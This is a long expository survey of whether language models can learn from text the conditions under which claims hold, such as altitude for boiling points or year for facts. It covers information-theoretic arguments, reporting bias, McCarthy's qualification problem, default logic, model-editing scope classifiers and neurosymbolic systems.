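A condition that changes whether a claim is true usually also changes what people write. Diaries from mountain expeditions report lower boiling points for water than cookbooks do, and American newspapers from 2012 and 2019 name different presidents. According to the view that models learn scope from text, these differences are enough for a model to learn the conditions without anyone labelling them.

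### The reward for using a condition

When a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, and training lowers the average loss. Take a statement with a subject S, a relation R and an answer O, and let A be a condition that the text mentions, such as the year. The best predictor that ignores A has an average loss of H(O | S, R), the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain it is given the subject and relation alone. The best predictor that uses A has an average loss of H(O | A, S, R). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

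I(O; A | S, R) = H(O | S, R) − H(O | A, S, R)

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the condition makes no difference to the probabilities of the answers.

For example, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019. Suppose the two clubs appear equally often in a corpus after "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for". Without the year, a model can do no better than assign each club a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. With the year, it can assign the right club a probability of 1, for a loss of 0 bits. If only one sentence in ten gives the year and the others contain no clue to it, using the year reduces the average loss by 0.1 bits per sentence.

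The benefit is small for one footballer, but years also help to predict the names of presidents, champions and chief executives. A general way of using the year improves all of these predictions, while memorization takes up extra capacity for each pair of year and name. This is probably the best reason to expect a model to pass the transfer test in addition to the easier tests.

Using a stated condition reduces a model's prediction loss less when exceptions are rare. Suppose 5% of texts about boiling water come from a mountain hut at 3,000 metres, and every text gives the altitude. Using the altitude to predict the boiling point then reduces the loss by about 0.29 bits per text. If 0.1% of the texts come from the hut, the reduction is about 0.01 bits. On this view, models should learn common conditions well and rare ones late or not at all.

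*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested the basic idea in an artificial language, where the condition could be controlled exactly. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, and some models were trained with labels identifying the grammar in front of half their sentences. These models predicted new sentences much better when the label was present. Without it, they did no better than a model trained without labels. The formula implies this result, because a condition reduces the loss only when the model has access to it.

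### The argument from silence

Most texts about boiling water don't mention air pressure at all. If writers mention it mainly when it is unusual, though, its absence is informative. Suppose that 5 per cent of the pots people write about are at high altitude, that writers there mention the altitude 80 per cent of the time, and that writers at sea level never do. The probability that a pot is at high altitude, given that the text doesn't mention it, is then

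(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

So silence lowers the probability from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. A model that continues "water boils at" with "100" may be relying on this drop, and if so, it has taken pressure into account.

The argument's strength depends on how reliably writers mention the unusual case. Zhao (2026) works this out in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* for people learning a grammar, who must decide whether an expression they have never heard is forbidden or merely rare. The chance of hearing a permitted expression on a given occasion is q × r, where q is the probability that the occasion calls for its meaning and r is the probability that the speaker then chooses that form. The lower this product, the weaker the evidence from silence. For water, q is the chance that altitude matters to what the writer is describing, and r is the chance that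 the writer then mentions it. If mountain writers mention altitude only 10 per cent of the time, silence lowers the probability of high altitude from 5 to 4.5 per cent.

Zhao also proves that omissions of an expression across many independent settings are stronger evidence that it isn't permitted than the same number of omissions in one setting. Suppose a learner has no idea how often a speaker would use the expression if it were permitted. Sixteen omissions by one speaker lower the odds that it is permitted by a factor of only 17, because that speaker may dislike it. One omission each by sixteen unrelated speakers lowers the odds by a factor of 65,536. Cookbook authors copy one another's habits, so a million recipes that omit an expression are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

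A related proof concerns language models directly. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, argue that a learner can get meaning from text alone, against Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who deny it. They assume that writers try to be informative and brief, and so avoid telling readers what they already know. After "John has three cats", for instance, "John has at least two cats" is as pointless as saying the second sentence twice. For such writers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

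p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares how likely the writer is to add y with how likely the writer is to stop. An ideal language model knows all four probabilities, so anyone could read entailments off it.

The proof is about entailment, which is hard to test this way in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing it by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. They also doubted that the neural models of 2022 estimated the probabilities of rare sentences well enough for the test. Still, the proof shows that what writers leave out can carry information about what they mean.

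Some evidence suggests that real models recover what writers leave out. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour, and suggested that models would inherit this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colours of objects. Large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 did significantly better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgments. However, a large corpus also contains some texts that state the obvious, so the models may not have inferred these colours from what writers left out.

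Models do learn from some kinds of indirect evidence. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) removed all direct examples and identified the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest. For all 15, retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group. But the experiment measured the effect of sentences that were present in the text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of what the text leaves unsaid.

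The best example of a learned default may be the current year. Writers seldom state it, but they use the past tense for earlier years and the future tense for later ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tense to infer which year each of 13 models treated as the present. That year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the model's training data, and it shifted when the mix of training text changed between stages. The models had learned an unstated condition, though the year they learned was right for the training texts and would be wrong for someone using the model two years later.

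### Text with dates

Researchers can make conditions more explicit by adding them to the training text, as Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) did with dates in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They worried that a model trained on undated text would average over conflicting facts and have little confidence in any of a sportsman's several clubs. They trained one model on news articles from 2010 to 2018 with a prefix such as "year: 2014", and another on the same articles without it. Both models then completed statements whose answers change over time, such as one about Ronaldo's club.

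The dates helped a little. Overlap with the right answer was scored from 0 to 100. For the years covered by training, the dated model scored 29.6 and the undated model 28.1. For 2019 and 2020, the dated model scored 22.2 and the undated model 19.8. The undated model often named whoever had been more prominent over the whole period, which is what averaging would produce. Larger models generally gained more from the dates. The low scores suggest that the main obstacle was missing knowledge, since a date can only help a model choose between facts it has learned.

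A model that has learned both an earlier fact and the one that replaced it may still give the wrong one. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to take place. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021, the year to which the organisers later postponed them. The paper also cites research that located attention heads specialised in recalling time-dependent facts, so a model that makes this mistake may still have an internal means of using dates.

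Developers who need a firm guarantee keep later text out of the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TypewriterLM, which was trained on English from before 1913. Each model's period is fixed in its weights, so users change the period by switching models.

### Text with sources

A text's source often indicates where and for whom its claims hold. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of every document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

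Naming a source before a question also affected the model's answers. The model got 60.9 per cent of a set of common-sense questions right when the name of a trivia site came first, and 53.6 per cent when the name was 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. So a marker from training can affect how a model answers a question that has no other connection to the source.

In the same experiments, replacing each website's name with a random string gave the same average score, so telling the model which documents came from the same website was enough to speed up learning. This fits the mutual-information argument, in which a label's meaning does not matter as long as the label predicts the text. But it also makes faster training weak evidence that the model has learned what a source implies about a claim.

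Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that full web addresses and finely graded quality scores sped up training, but coarse quality and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Coarse labels probably add little because a model can infer them from the first few lines of a text. They also point out that the end of a web address often summarises the page, which lets the model copy some of the words it is about to predict.

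The closest experiment to a test of scope-tracking uses questions whose right answers depend on the country. A model asked when the school year starts will tend to answer September, which is right for the United States and wrong for Australia or Japan. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) wrote 1,700 such questions, each with different right answers in two countries, and counted how often a model preferred the locally right answer in both. They trained some models on news articles with a header giving the web address, country and continent, and others on articles without the header. At test time, both kinds of model received the country in the prompt.

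| Model size | Trained without headers | Trained with headers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

The headers helped, but model size mattered far more. The larger model reached 21 per cent without headers in its training data, presumably because ordinary articles contain plenty of place names. That result supports the view more directly than the gains from headers do, since most text has no headers. Still, the best of these models failed on three pairs out of four, and all of them are tiny by the standards of late 2026. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent's articles out of training, headers for that continent did not make up for the missing text.

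Training with labels can even make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. In the artificial language of Higuchi and colleagues, a model that had never seen labels completed 81 per cent of sentences correctly after a prompt of five symbols. A model trained with full labels completed none correctly, and a probe could recover almost nothing about the grammar from its activations. After 25 symbols, both were right about 83 per cent of the time. The second model seems to have come to depend on the labels and to have been slower to infer the condition from the text itself. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept the website names throughout training. The model's average score without the names was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for standard training. This is a serious drawback because users' prompts are often short and rarely state every condition.

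### Text with signs of reliability or certainty

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a marker can change how much a model learns from a statement. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on questions about them, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings, the first always marking definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions and the second always marking ones that didn't. The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, which were all correct whichever string they began with. Afterwards, it answered questions better about the new aliases whose definitions began with the first string.

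The effect was small and the data were artificial. The marker influenced what the model learned, but there was no sign that the model had stored it with the claim. When the model answered a question about an alias, a linear probe couldn't identify which string had introduced the definition, though it could when the alias was placed before the string. A model like this would learn more from reliable sources overall, but it probably couldn't identify the source of a particular claim, or disregard that source when a question called for it.

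Models also pick up preferences between sources from ordinary training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information attributed to governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favored the right source when several in the prompt disagreed. Llama models tended to accept the first source, and GPT-4o often accepted the last.

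The most extensive recent experiment with certainty markers is SYNTH, a corpus that the company PleIAs generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its training examples include reasoning traces, which precede the answer and use symbols to mark individual steps as certain or uncertain. *It's All Training* (2026) reports results for four models trained on this corpus. The researchers sorted each model's traces by whether certain or uncertain symbols were more common and scored the answers for factual accuracy. In the three larger models, scores were lower when uncertain symbols were more common (0.25 versus 0.35, 0.40 versus 0.44, and 0.41 versus 0.50). In the smallest model, which has 56 million parameters, the score was 0.17 in both cases. All four models also made fewer factual claims when uncertain symbols were more common.

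So three of the models had learned to use the symbols roughly as intended. But this is only a correlation, since an obscure topic could produce both the uncertain symbols and the mistakes without the symbols influencing the answer. Retraining one of the larger models without reasoning traces left its factual recall almost unchanged, which suggests that the symbols reflect what a model knows more than they improve its recall. Such markers can also fail in individual cases. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty marker that sometimes appeared before right answers and was sometimes missing before wrong ones. Even a perfect certainty marker would express a model's confidence in a claim without specifying the conditions under which the claim holds.

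### What would refute the view

No experiment could refute the formula itself, because a predictor that ignores an informative condition can't have the lowest possible loss. But real models are not ideal predictors, so the view could easily be false of them. A researcher could test this by choosing a condition that the training text states often and that changes the answer, confirming that the model has learned both answers, and then changing only the condition in the prompt. If the answer stayed the same, and neither more data nor a larger model helped, the view would be wrong about that condition. Mukherjee and colleagues used a design close to this one, and their results so far support the view, since switching between countries increased with model size.

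The view predicts that models will fail on rare conditions, so such failures would not count against it. This makes it too easy to defend after the fact. A fair test would first use an open training corpus to estimate how many bits learning each of many conditions would reduce prediction loss by, and then check whether models are most sensitive to the conditions with the largest reductions. If sensitivity were unrelated to the size of the reduction, the reward for better prediction would not explain what models learn about scope.

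A researcher could test the argument from silence separately by training two models on texts about the same pots of water, with 5 per cent of the pots at high altitude. In one corpus, writers would mention altitude only when it is high, and then 80 per cent of the time. In the other, they would mention it just as often overall, but at random, whether or not it is high. Given a text that doesn't mention altitude, the first model should assign a probability of about 1 per cent to a lower boiling point, and the second 5 per cent. If both assigned 5 per cent, the first model would have learned nothing from its writers' silence.

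## The view that text leaves scope out

A doctor on a children's ward tells a nurse, "This drug is safe." She means safe for children, and she doesn't say so because they both know where they are. A colleague on an adult ward uses the same words to mean that the drug is safe for adults. Someone who has only the sentence can't tell which claim the speaker made. The argument from silence doesn't help, because neither doctor thinks of her own ward as the unusual case. According to the view that text leaves scope out, speakers normally omit the conditions they share with their audience, so their words don't fully determine the scope of their claims, and a model trained on those words can't recover it.

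### What people don't bother to write

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) defines "reporting bias" as the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and phrases like "my eyes" outnumber phrases like "my spleen" by about 390 to 1. Per mile travelled in the United States, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as aeroplanes, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more, which explains part of the mismatch. People also prefer to write about what is interesting.

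Reporting bias can distort frequencies and also hide the limits of a generalization. Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in the database from that period was famous and it had no record of how they had come to be included.

Writers do reveal some of what they take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Sentences of the second kind are especially useful for learning scope because they pair a general expectation with a case where it failed. "The water was boiling, but the potatoes stayed hard" would be such a clue about altitude. This is a partial reply, because such clues cover only exceptions that somebody noticed and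 thought worth mentioning.

### Conditions nobody could finish listing

Paying people to write down the obvious would not eliminate reporting bias, because they would never finish. The computer scientist John McCarthy explains why in *Circumscription* (1980). To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Someone can always think of another requirement, however many a programmer adds to the rule for crossing. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. It is the counterpart for actions of the indefinite clauses that philosophers find in laws.

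He illustrates it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. A solver suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy answered that a reasoner doesn't need the full list. It can use the rule that a boat will get you across unless something prevents it, and assume that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If it learns that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. A model could learn such a rule from text, along with many of the obstacles, but it would still miss any obstacle that it had never read about and couldn't infer.

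Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested using probabilities instead. He replied that people settle on the normal reading before they consider bridges or sea monsters, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This objection has less force against language models. A model assigns some probability, though possibly a poor one, to every string of tokens, including "a sea monster swallowed the boat", without anyone listing the possibilities in advance.

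### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. In one thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable and reads the messages between two people. It may learn to predict the messages, but it has never observed the world they are about. They also imagine a model trained on Java code without any inputs or outputs. They write that asking it to run a program would be unfair because its training data lack the necessary information, and more code of the same kind would not supply it.

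Real code comes with tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 after the program has set x to 3. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count this ability as access to more than form.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from such assertions. Their learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. It can always work out which expressions are equivalent if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, but this may be impossible if values change with context. Their example is a function that returns "True" when a number n is below a hidden limit, which may be infinite. If the learner tries 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000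 and gets "True" each time, the limit could still be 1,000,001, and no finite number of tests can establish that it is infinite.

This resembles the problem of finding a claim's scope, since a claim that has held in every case so far may fail just beyond the last one. But the proof requires the learner to be right for every possible n. If only numbers up to a million matter, about 20 tests will locate the limit, because each test can halve the remaining range. Merrill, Goldberg and their co-authors also say they prove nothing about natural languages. Their positive result doesn't apply to natural language either, according to *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), because an expression's value there can depend on its context.

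Merrill and colleagues proved in 2022 that an ideal model's probabilities reveal entailments, provided that writers are cooperative. This directly answers Bender and Koller for one part of meaning. Scope also allows a simpler reply, because the link between "summit camp" and a lower boiling point is a relation between pieces of text. A model can learn that link without encountering water, whether or not it understands what it is writing about.

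### A limit on recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, measure how much is missing when a reader has only the words. Their three quantities are the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C. Context is everything except the current utterance, including the place, the people and the earlier conversation. It affects both what the speaker wants to convey and how she words it. A human listener has U and C, but a text-only model has only U. The model turns U into an internal representation, from which a decoder estimates M.

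The formula for how much a condition helps prediction, rearranged, splits the uncertainty that remains after reading the utterance into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about meaning that remains when a listener knows both the words and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is small because people generally understand one another. If so, nearly all the uncertainty left by the words alone is I(M; C | U), the part that knowing the context would remove.

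Suppose that "This drug is safe" comes equally often from the children's ward and the adult ward, and always means "for the patients here". Then

H(M | U) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

Anyone who knows the ward has no uncertainty about which patients the doctor means, so the context supplies the full bit of information. A reader who doesn't know the ward can't do better than 50 per cent. If nine in ten of the sentences come from the adult ward, the uncertainty without context falls to 0.47 bits, and a reader who always assumes adults is right 90 per cent of the time but misunderstands every doctor on the children's ward.

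Theorem 1 turns the uncertainty into a ceiling on accuracy. If there are |M| possible meanings, with |M| greater than 2, and the decoder is right with probability p, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The proof combines Fano's inequality, a standard result relating uncertainty to error, with the fact that processing an utterance cannot add information about the meaning that the utterance lacked. The ceiling therefore applies to a model of any size, trained on any amount of data. (With two meanings the denominator is zero, but Fano's inequality in its usual form gives the 50 per cent for the two wards.)

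The true limit can be well below this ceiling. One of the artificial languages that Cheng and Cotterell built has ten equally likely meanings. Forty per cent of utterances determine the meaning, and the rest give no information about it without the context. The best possible guesser is right 46 per cent of the time, while the theorem's ceiling is about 66 per cent.

Theorem 2 is meant to extend the result to continuous meanings, such as shades of colour, where a guess counts as right if it is within a distance ε of the intended meaning. The proof uses reference points at least 2ε apart and assumes that a good enough guess always has the same nearest reference point as the true meaning, which is not always so. Suppose a speaker means an air pressure between 70 and 100 kPa, with all values equally likely, and ε is 15 kPa. A guess of 85 is practically always good enough. But with reference points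 at 70 and 100, the one nearest the true value is 70 half the time and 100 the other half, so the proof would wrongly cap success at 50 per cent. The argument works if the reference points are the only possible meanings, and Theorem 1 doesn't depend on this step.

Cheng and Cotterell also tested Theorem 1 on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the context makes it clear, and did so in about 20 per cent of the lines. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant, and the theorem's ceiling on accuracy was about 93 per cent. A rule that copied the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", reached 85 per cent. Decoders trained on the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better than the rule. These models are small, but the ceiling would be the same for larger ones.

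### What the rest of the text can supply

The models in that experiment received each subtitle on its own. A model that reads the whole script has part of the context, because C includes the earlier conversation. Most documents also supply some context. If the page around "This drug is safe" reveals the ward with 95 per cent reliability, the remaining uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, and the best possible accuracy rises to 95 per cent. Theorem 1 still applies, with the whole page in place of the sentence. Asking the user a question can also supply context, but Cheng and Cotterell leave this out because they consider only single, one-way messages.

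Other documents can provide knowledge of when the doctor's claim is true. A paediatric handbook may state that the drug harms children under two, and a model trained on it can correctly answer a question about a one-year-old even if it can't interpret the doctor's sentence. But no number of handbooks will reveal which ward she was on, so they don't raise the limit on how well a model can recover her meaning. Even a model that recovered it exactly might repeat her mistake.

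Cheng and Cotterell write that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". This is right about what a speaker means on a particular occasion, given only her words. But a model might still learn the conditions under which a claim is true by combining many texts that each mention a few of them. Tracking scope mostly depends on those conditions, so the theorem supports this view less than it appears to. The theorem matters more when someone uses the model. If a user asks "Is this drug safe?" without mentioning a patient, no amount of training would let the model determine whether the patient is a child. It has to guess, ask, or state the condition in its answer.

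### Images, code and feedback

Developers no longer train models on text alone. A photograph in the prompt can supply part of the context, for example by showing a child in the bed, and this raises the limit on how well a model can recover the user's meaning. Training on photographs doesn't raise that limit when the prompt contains only words. Three of the six models in the Mandarin experiment had been trained on images, and they had the same limit as the others.

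People leave things out of image captions too, which may limit how much images help a model learn when claims are true. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note that someone is more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of LAION's roughly two billion captions describe where things are relative to one another. Across 32 versions of the image-and-text model OpenCLIP, more training data and larger models did not improve answers about spatial relations or about before and after. Both improved counting, but far too slowly to reach human accuracy. A climber might likewise caption a photo of a thermometer in boiling water "made it!" without mentioning the altitude.

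Asking for the missing information worked much better. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photos under standard instructions, two captions mentioned something absent from the photo and two related the scene to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. This suggests that people had left such details out because nobody had asked for them, not because they are hard to put into words. The OpenCLIP result doesn't extend to every model. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about 97 per cent on both the spatial and the before-and-after questions, but only 65 per cent on negation. Its training data are not public, so it is unclear whether scale or better data made the difference.

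Running code is a more complete remedy for claims about software. If a function works in one version of a library and fails in another, running it in both reveals the condition even if the function's author never wrote it down. Bender and Koller's Java example assumes that the model never receives a program's output, which is no longer true when the model can run code. Human feedback is less reliable because the people who rate a model's answers may share the assumptions of the people who wrote its training text. For example, a rater in Amsterdam, which is near sea level, has little reason to mark down "water boils at 100 °C" for leaving out air pressure.

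## The view that scope needs a separate mechanism

On this view, the conditions on a claim should be stored explicitly, and a procedure should check them before applying the claim. For example, a hospital that never wants its software to recommend a certain drug for children under two can write a rule that checks the patient's age. Anyone can confirm by reading the code that the check runs for every patient. If the hospital uses a language model instead, it can train the model on the condition, repeat the condition in the prompt and measure how often the answers follow it. But even 10,000 correct answers don't guarantee that the next one will be correct, because the model has no separate step at which it must check the age.

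The argument rests on how networks store what they learn. Training on cookbooks and on expedition diaries adjusts the same weights, so a model has no record for "water boils at 100 °C" with a field for air pressure. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes a fact in a model as a pattern across billions of weights, each of which also takes part in thousands of unrelated facts. If a prompt mentions altitude, that may change the model's answer, or the more common association with 100 °C may outweigh it.

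In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Doug Lenat, who started the Cyc database, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make a broader case for explicit knowledge. They argue that training teaches language models to produce plausible text, which need not be correct. An inference engine, a program that derives conclusions from stated rules, records every step and the source of each premise. Lenat and Marcus recommend combining language models with inference engines.

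### Rules with exceptions

In classical logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion. If all birds fly and Chilly is a bird, then Chilly flies, and adding that Chilly is a flightless penguin only produces a contradiction. Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, lets a reasoner withdraw the conclusion instead. As Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) explain in *Know your exceptions*, a default rule has three parts:

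prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A reasoner that knows the prerequisite may draw the conclusion, provided that the justification is consistent with everything else it knows. The rule for birds is

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

Suppose the reasoner is given the facts that Tweety and Chilly are birds, that Chilly is a penguin and that no penguin flies. Nothing in those facts contradicts "Tweety flies", so the reasoner concludes that Tweety flies. "Chilly flies" does contradict them, so the rule doesn't apply to Chilly. The rule doesn't mention penguins, and nobody has to rewrite it to handle another exception, such as ostriches.

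The justification can also be a scope condition:

PotOfWater(x) : NearSeaLevel(x) / BoilsAt100(x)

If the reasoner doesn't know where a pot is, it concludes that the water in it boils at 100 °C. Once it learns that the pot is in a hut at 3,000 metres, it withdraws that conclusion. It needs another rule to conclude that the water boils at 90 °C.

Sacco and colleagues argue that a logic needs some way to identify exceptions to escape the dilemma that ceteris paribus laws are either false or trivial. Default logic identifies an exception when the default conclusion contradicts what the reasoner already knows. A reasoner that knows Chilly is a penguin, but not that penguins can't fly, will therefore conclude from "birds fly" that Chilly flies.

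Defaults can also conflict. If "penguins don't fly" is itself a default, Reiter's logic allows two sets of conclusions, one in which Chilly flies and one in which Chilly doesn't. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is true in every set, and a credulous one accepts whatever is true in at least one. Another solution is to rank the rules. ErgoAI, a logic language that Kifer and Swift (2026) describe in *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System*, lets a programmer label two rules and declare that one overrides the other.

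John McCarthy, who had named the qualification problem, later proposed attaching each statement to a named context. He wrote ist(c, p) for "proposition p is true in context c". Both of these can then be true:

ist(sea-level kitchen, "water boils at 100 °C")
ist(hut at 3,000 metres, "water boils at 90 °C")

"Lifting" rules determine which statements carry over from one context to another. For example, a boiling point carries over to any context with the same air pressure, and water's chemical formula carries over everywhere. Cyc groups its statements into contexts of this kind, called microtheories. Naming a context, such as a sea-level kitchen, avoids having to list everything that is true in it. But whoever writes the lifting rules still needs to know which features of the kitchen matter.

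### Deciding which questions a fact covers

When a fact changes after training, developers would like to correct it without retraining the whole model. Researchers call this model editing. Some methods rewrite the weights. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early alternative, SERAC, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps each correction in an external list. One entry might be "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". The scope of this edit is the set of questions whose answers it should change, including "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?"

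A small neural network, the scope classifier, estimates the probability g(z, x) that a question x is within the scope of an edit z. SERAC picks the edit z* with the highest probability and then answers as follows:

- if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, with h(z*, x), the output of a second small model trained to answer as if the edit were true;
- otherwise, with the original model's answer.

SERAC gave the intended answer to 91 per cent of difficult questions within an edit's scope, compared with 52 per cent for the next best method. Most of its errors came from the classifier. On in-scope questions that took some reasoning to connect to the edit, the classifier was right 86 per cent of the time and the second model 99 per cent. In a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly classified only 71 per cent of the out-of-scope claims that closely resembled an edit. One such claim gave an American football statistic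 for 1995 to 2017, whereas the edit covered 1995 to 2018.

Later work has also found that choosing the right edit is a weak point. According to *HoReN* (2026), editors of this type store facts faithfully but can't reliably find the right one for a reworded question as the store grows. *EngramEdit* (2026) tested 4,000 reworded questions after 2,000 edits. Fewer than 2 per cent failed to activate any update for their own fact, but these accounted for half of the wrong answers. But one of the best methods, from *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), sent over 93 per cent of reworded questions to the right edit and filtered out over 98 per cent of irrelevant questions.

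Singh argues that standard benchmarks can't test the scope decision. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three of them: reciting the stored fact, reasoning over retrieved text, or abstaining so that the unedited model answered. Choosing the best action for each question with hindsight gave 78.7 per cent correct answers, the same as one fixed rule. Abstaining was never the only right choice, because every question was about an edited fact. When Singh removed the relevant edit for half of the questions, abstaining became the only right choice for 52 of them.

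This conclusion is somewhat too broad. One of the three benchmarks, CounterFact, also has questions about similar subjects, whose answers an edit should not change, and Singh uses them elsewhere in the paper to compare editors. But the result shows that a high score on questions about edited facts is no evidence that a system will ignore an edit when it should.

The benchmark RippleEdits tests whether editing a fact also changes the facts that follow from it and leaves other facts about the same subject unchanged. In Singh's comparison, putting the new fact in the prompt worked best on two models, scoring 0.40 and 0.44, while the best editors scored 0.34 and 0.29. This counts against the need for a separate mechanism, because a model given the fact in its prompt must itself infer what the fact affects.

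A scope classifier also doesn't provide the guarantee that motivated the view, because it is a neural network trained on examples. It learns which questions are related to an edit, but doesn't check whether a condition holds. "At what temperature does water boil in La Paz?" is so close to "water boils at 100 °C" that a classifier could easily apply the stored fact. Keeping edits outside the model does provide a narrower guarantee. In Singh's own editor, if no edit applies, the output is identical to the original model's.

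### From text to rules

Hybrid systems give the decision to a symbolic engine, which derives conclusions from rules by fixed steps. A language model translates ordinary text into those rules. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, used answer set programming, a language in which the rule about birds is

flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)

Here "not" means that the engine can't derive that X is a penguin. The language model writes a program, the engine runs it, and the model then either accepts the output or revises the program. For comparison, Ishay and Lee also connected the models to an SMT solver, a type of engine that has no direct way to express "unless". They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, on two benchmarks of reasoning with exceptions. These are the average scores:

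| Task | Model alone | With an engine that handles exceptions | With an SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLogicNMR, sceptical | 59.0% | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous | 52.9% | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 82.1% | 60.1% |

The first engine helped a great deal on MultiLogicNMR, where guessing would score 33 per cent, but it didn't help overall on BoardgameQA. Ishay and Lee think this is because BoardgameQA states which rule takes priority, so a model can resolve the conflict by following a procedure, while MultiLogicNMR requires keeping track of several possible sets of conclusions. The SMT solver made the models worse on all three tasks, so an outside mechanism is only useful if its logic suits the claims.

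In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. Given some guidelines, a scenario and a hypothesis, a language model first selects the relevant clauses. It then extracts facts and relations and translates them into an ErgoAI program with rules and exceptions that override them. The system discards any lines that don't compile, and the ErgoAI engine runs the rest. The language model then reads the program and its results and makes the final decision on whether the guidelines support the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open.

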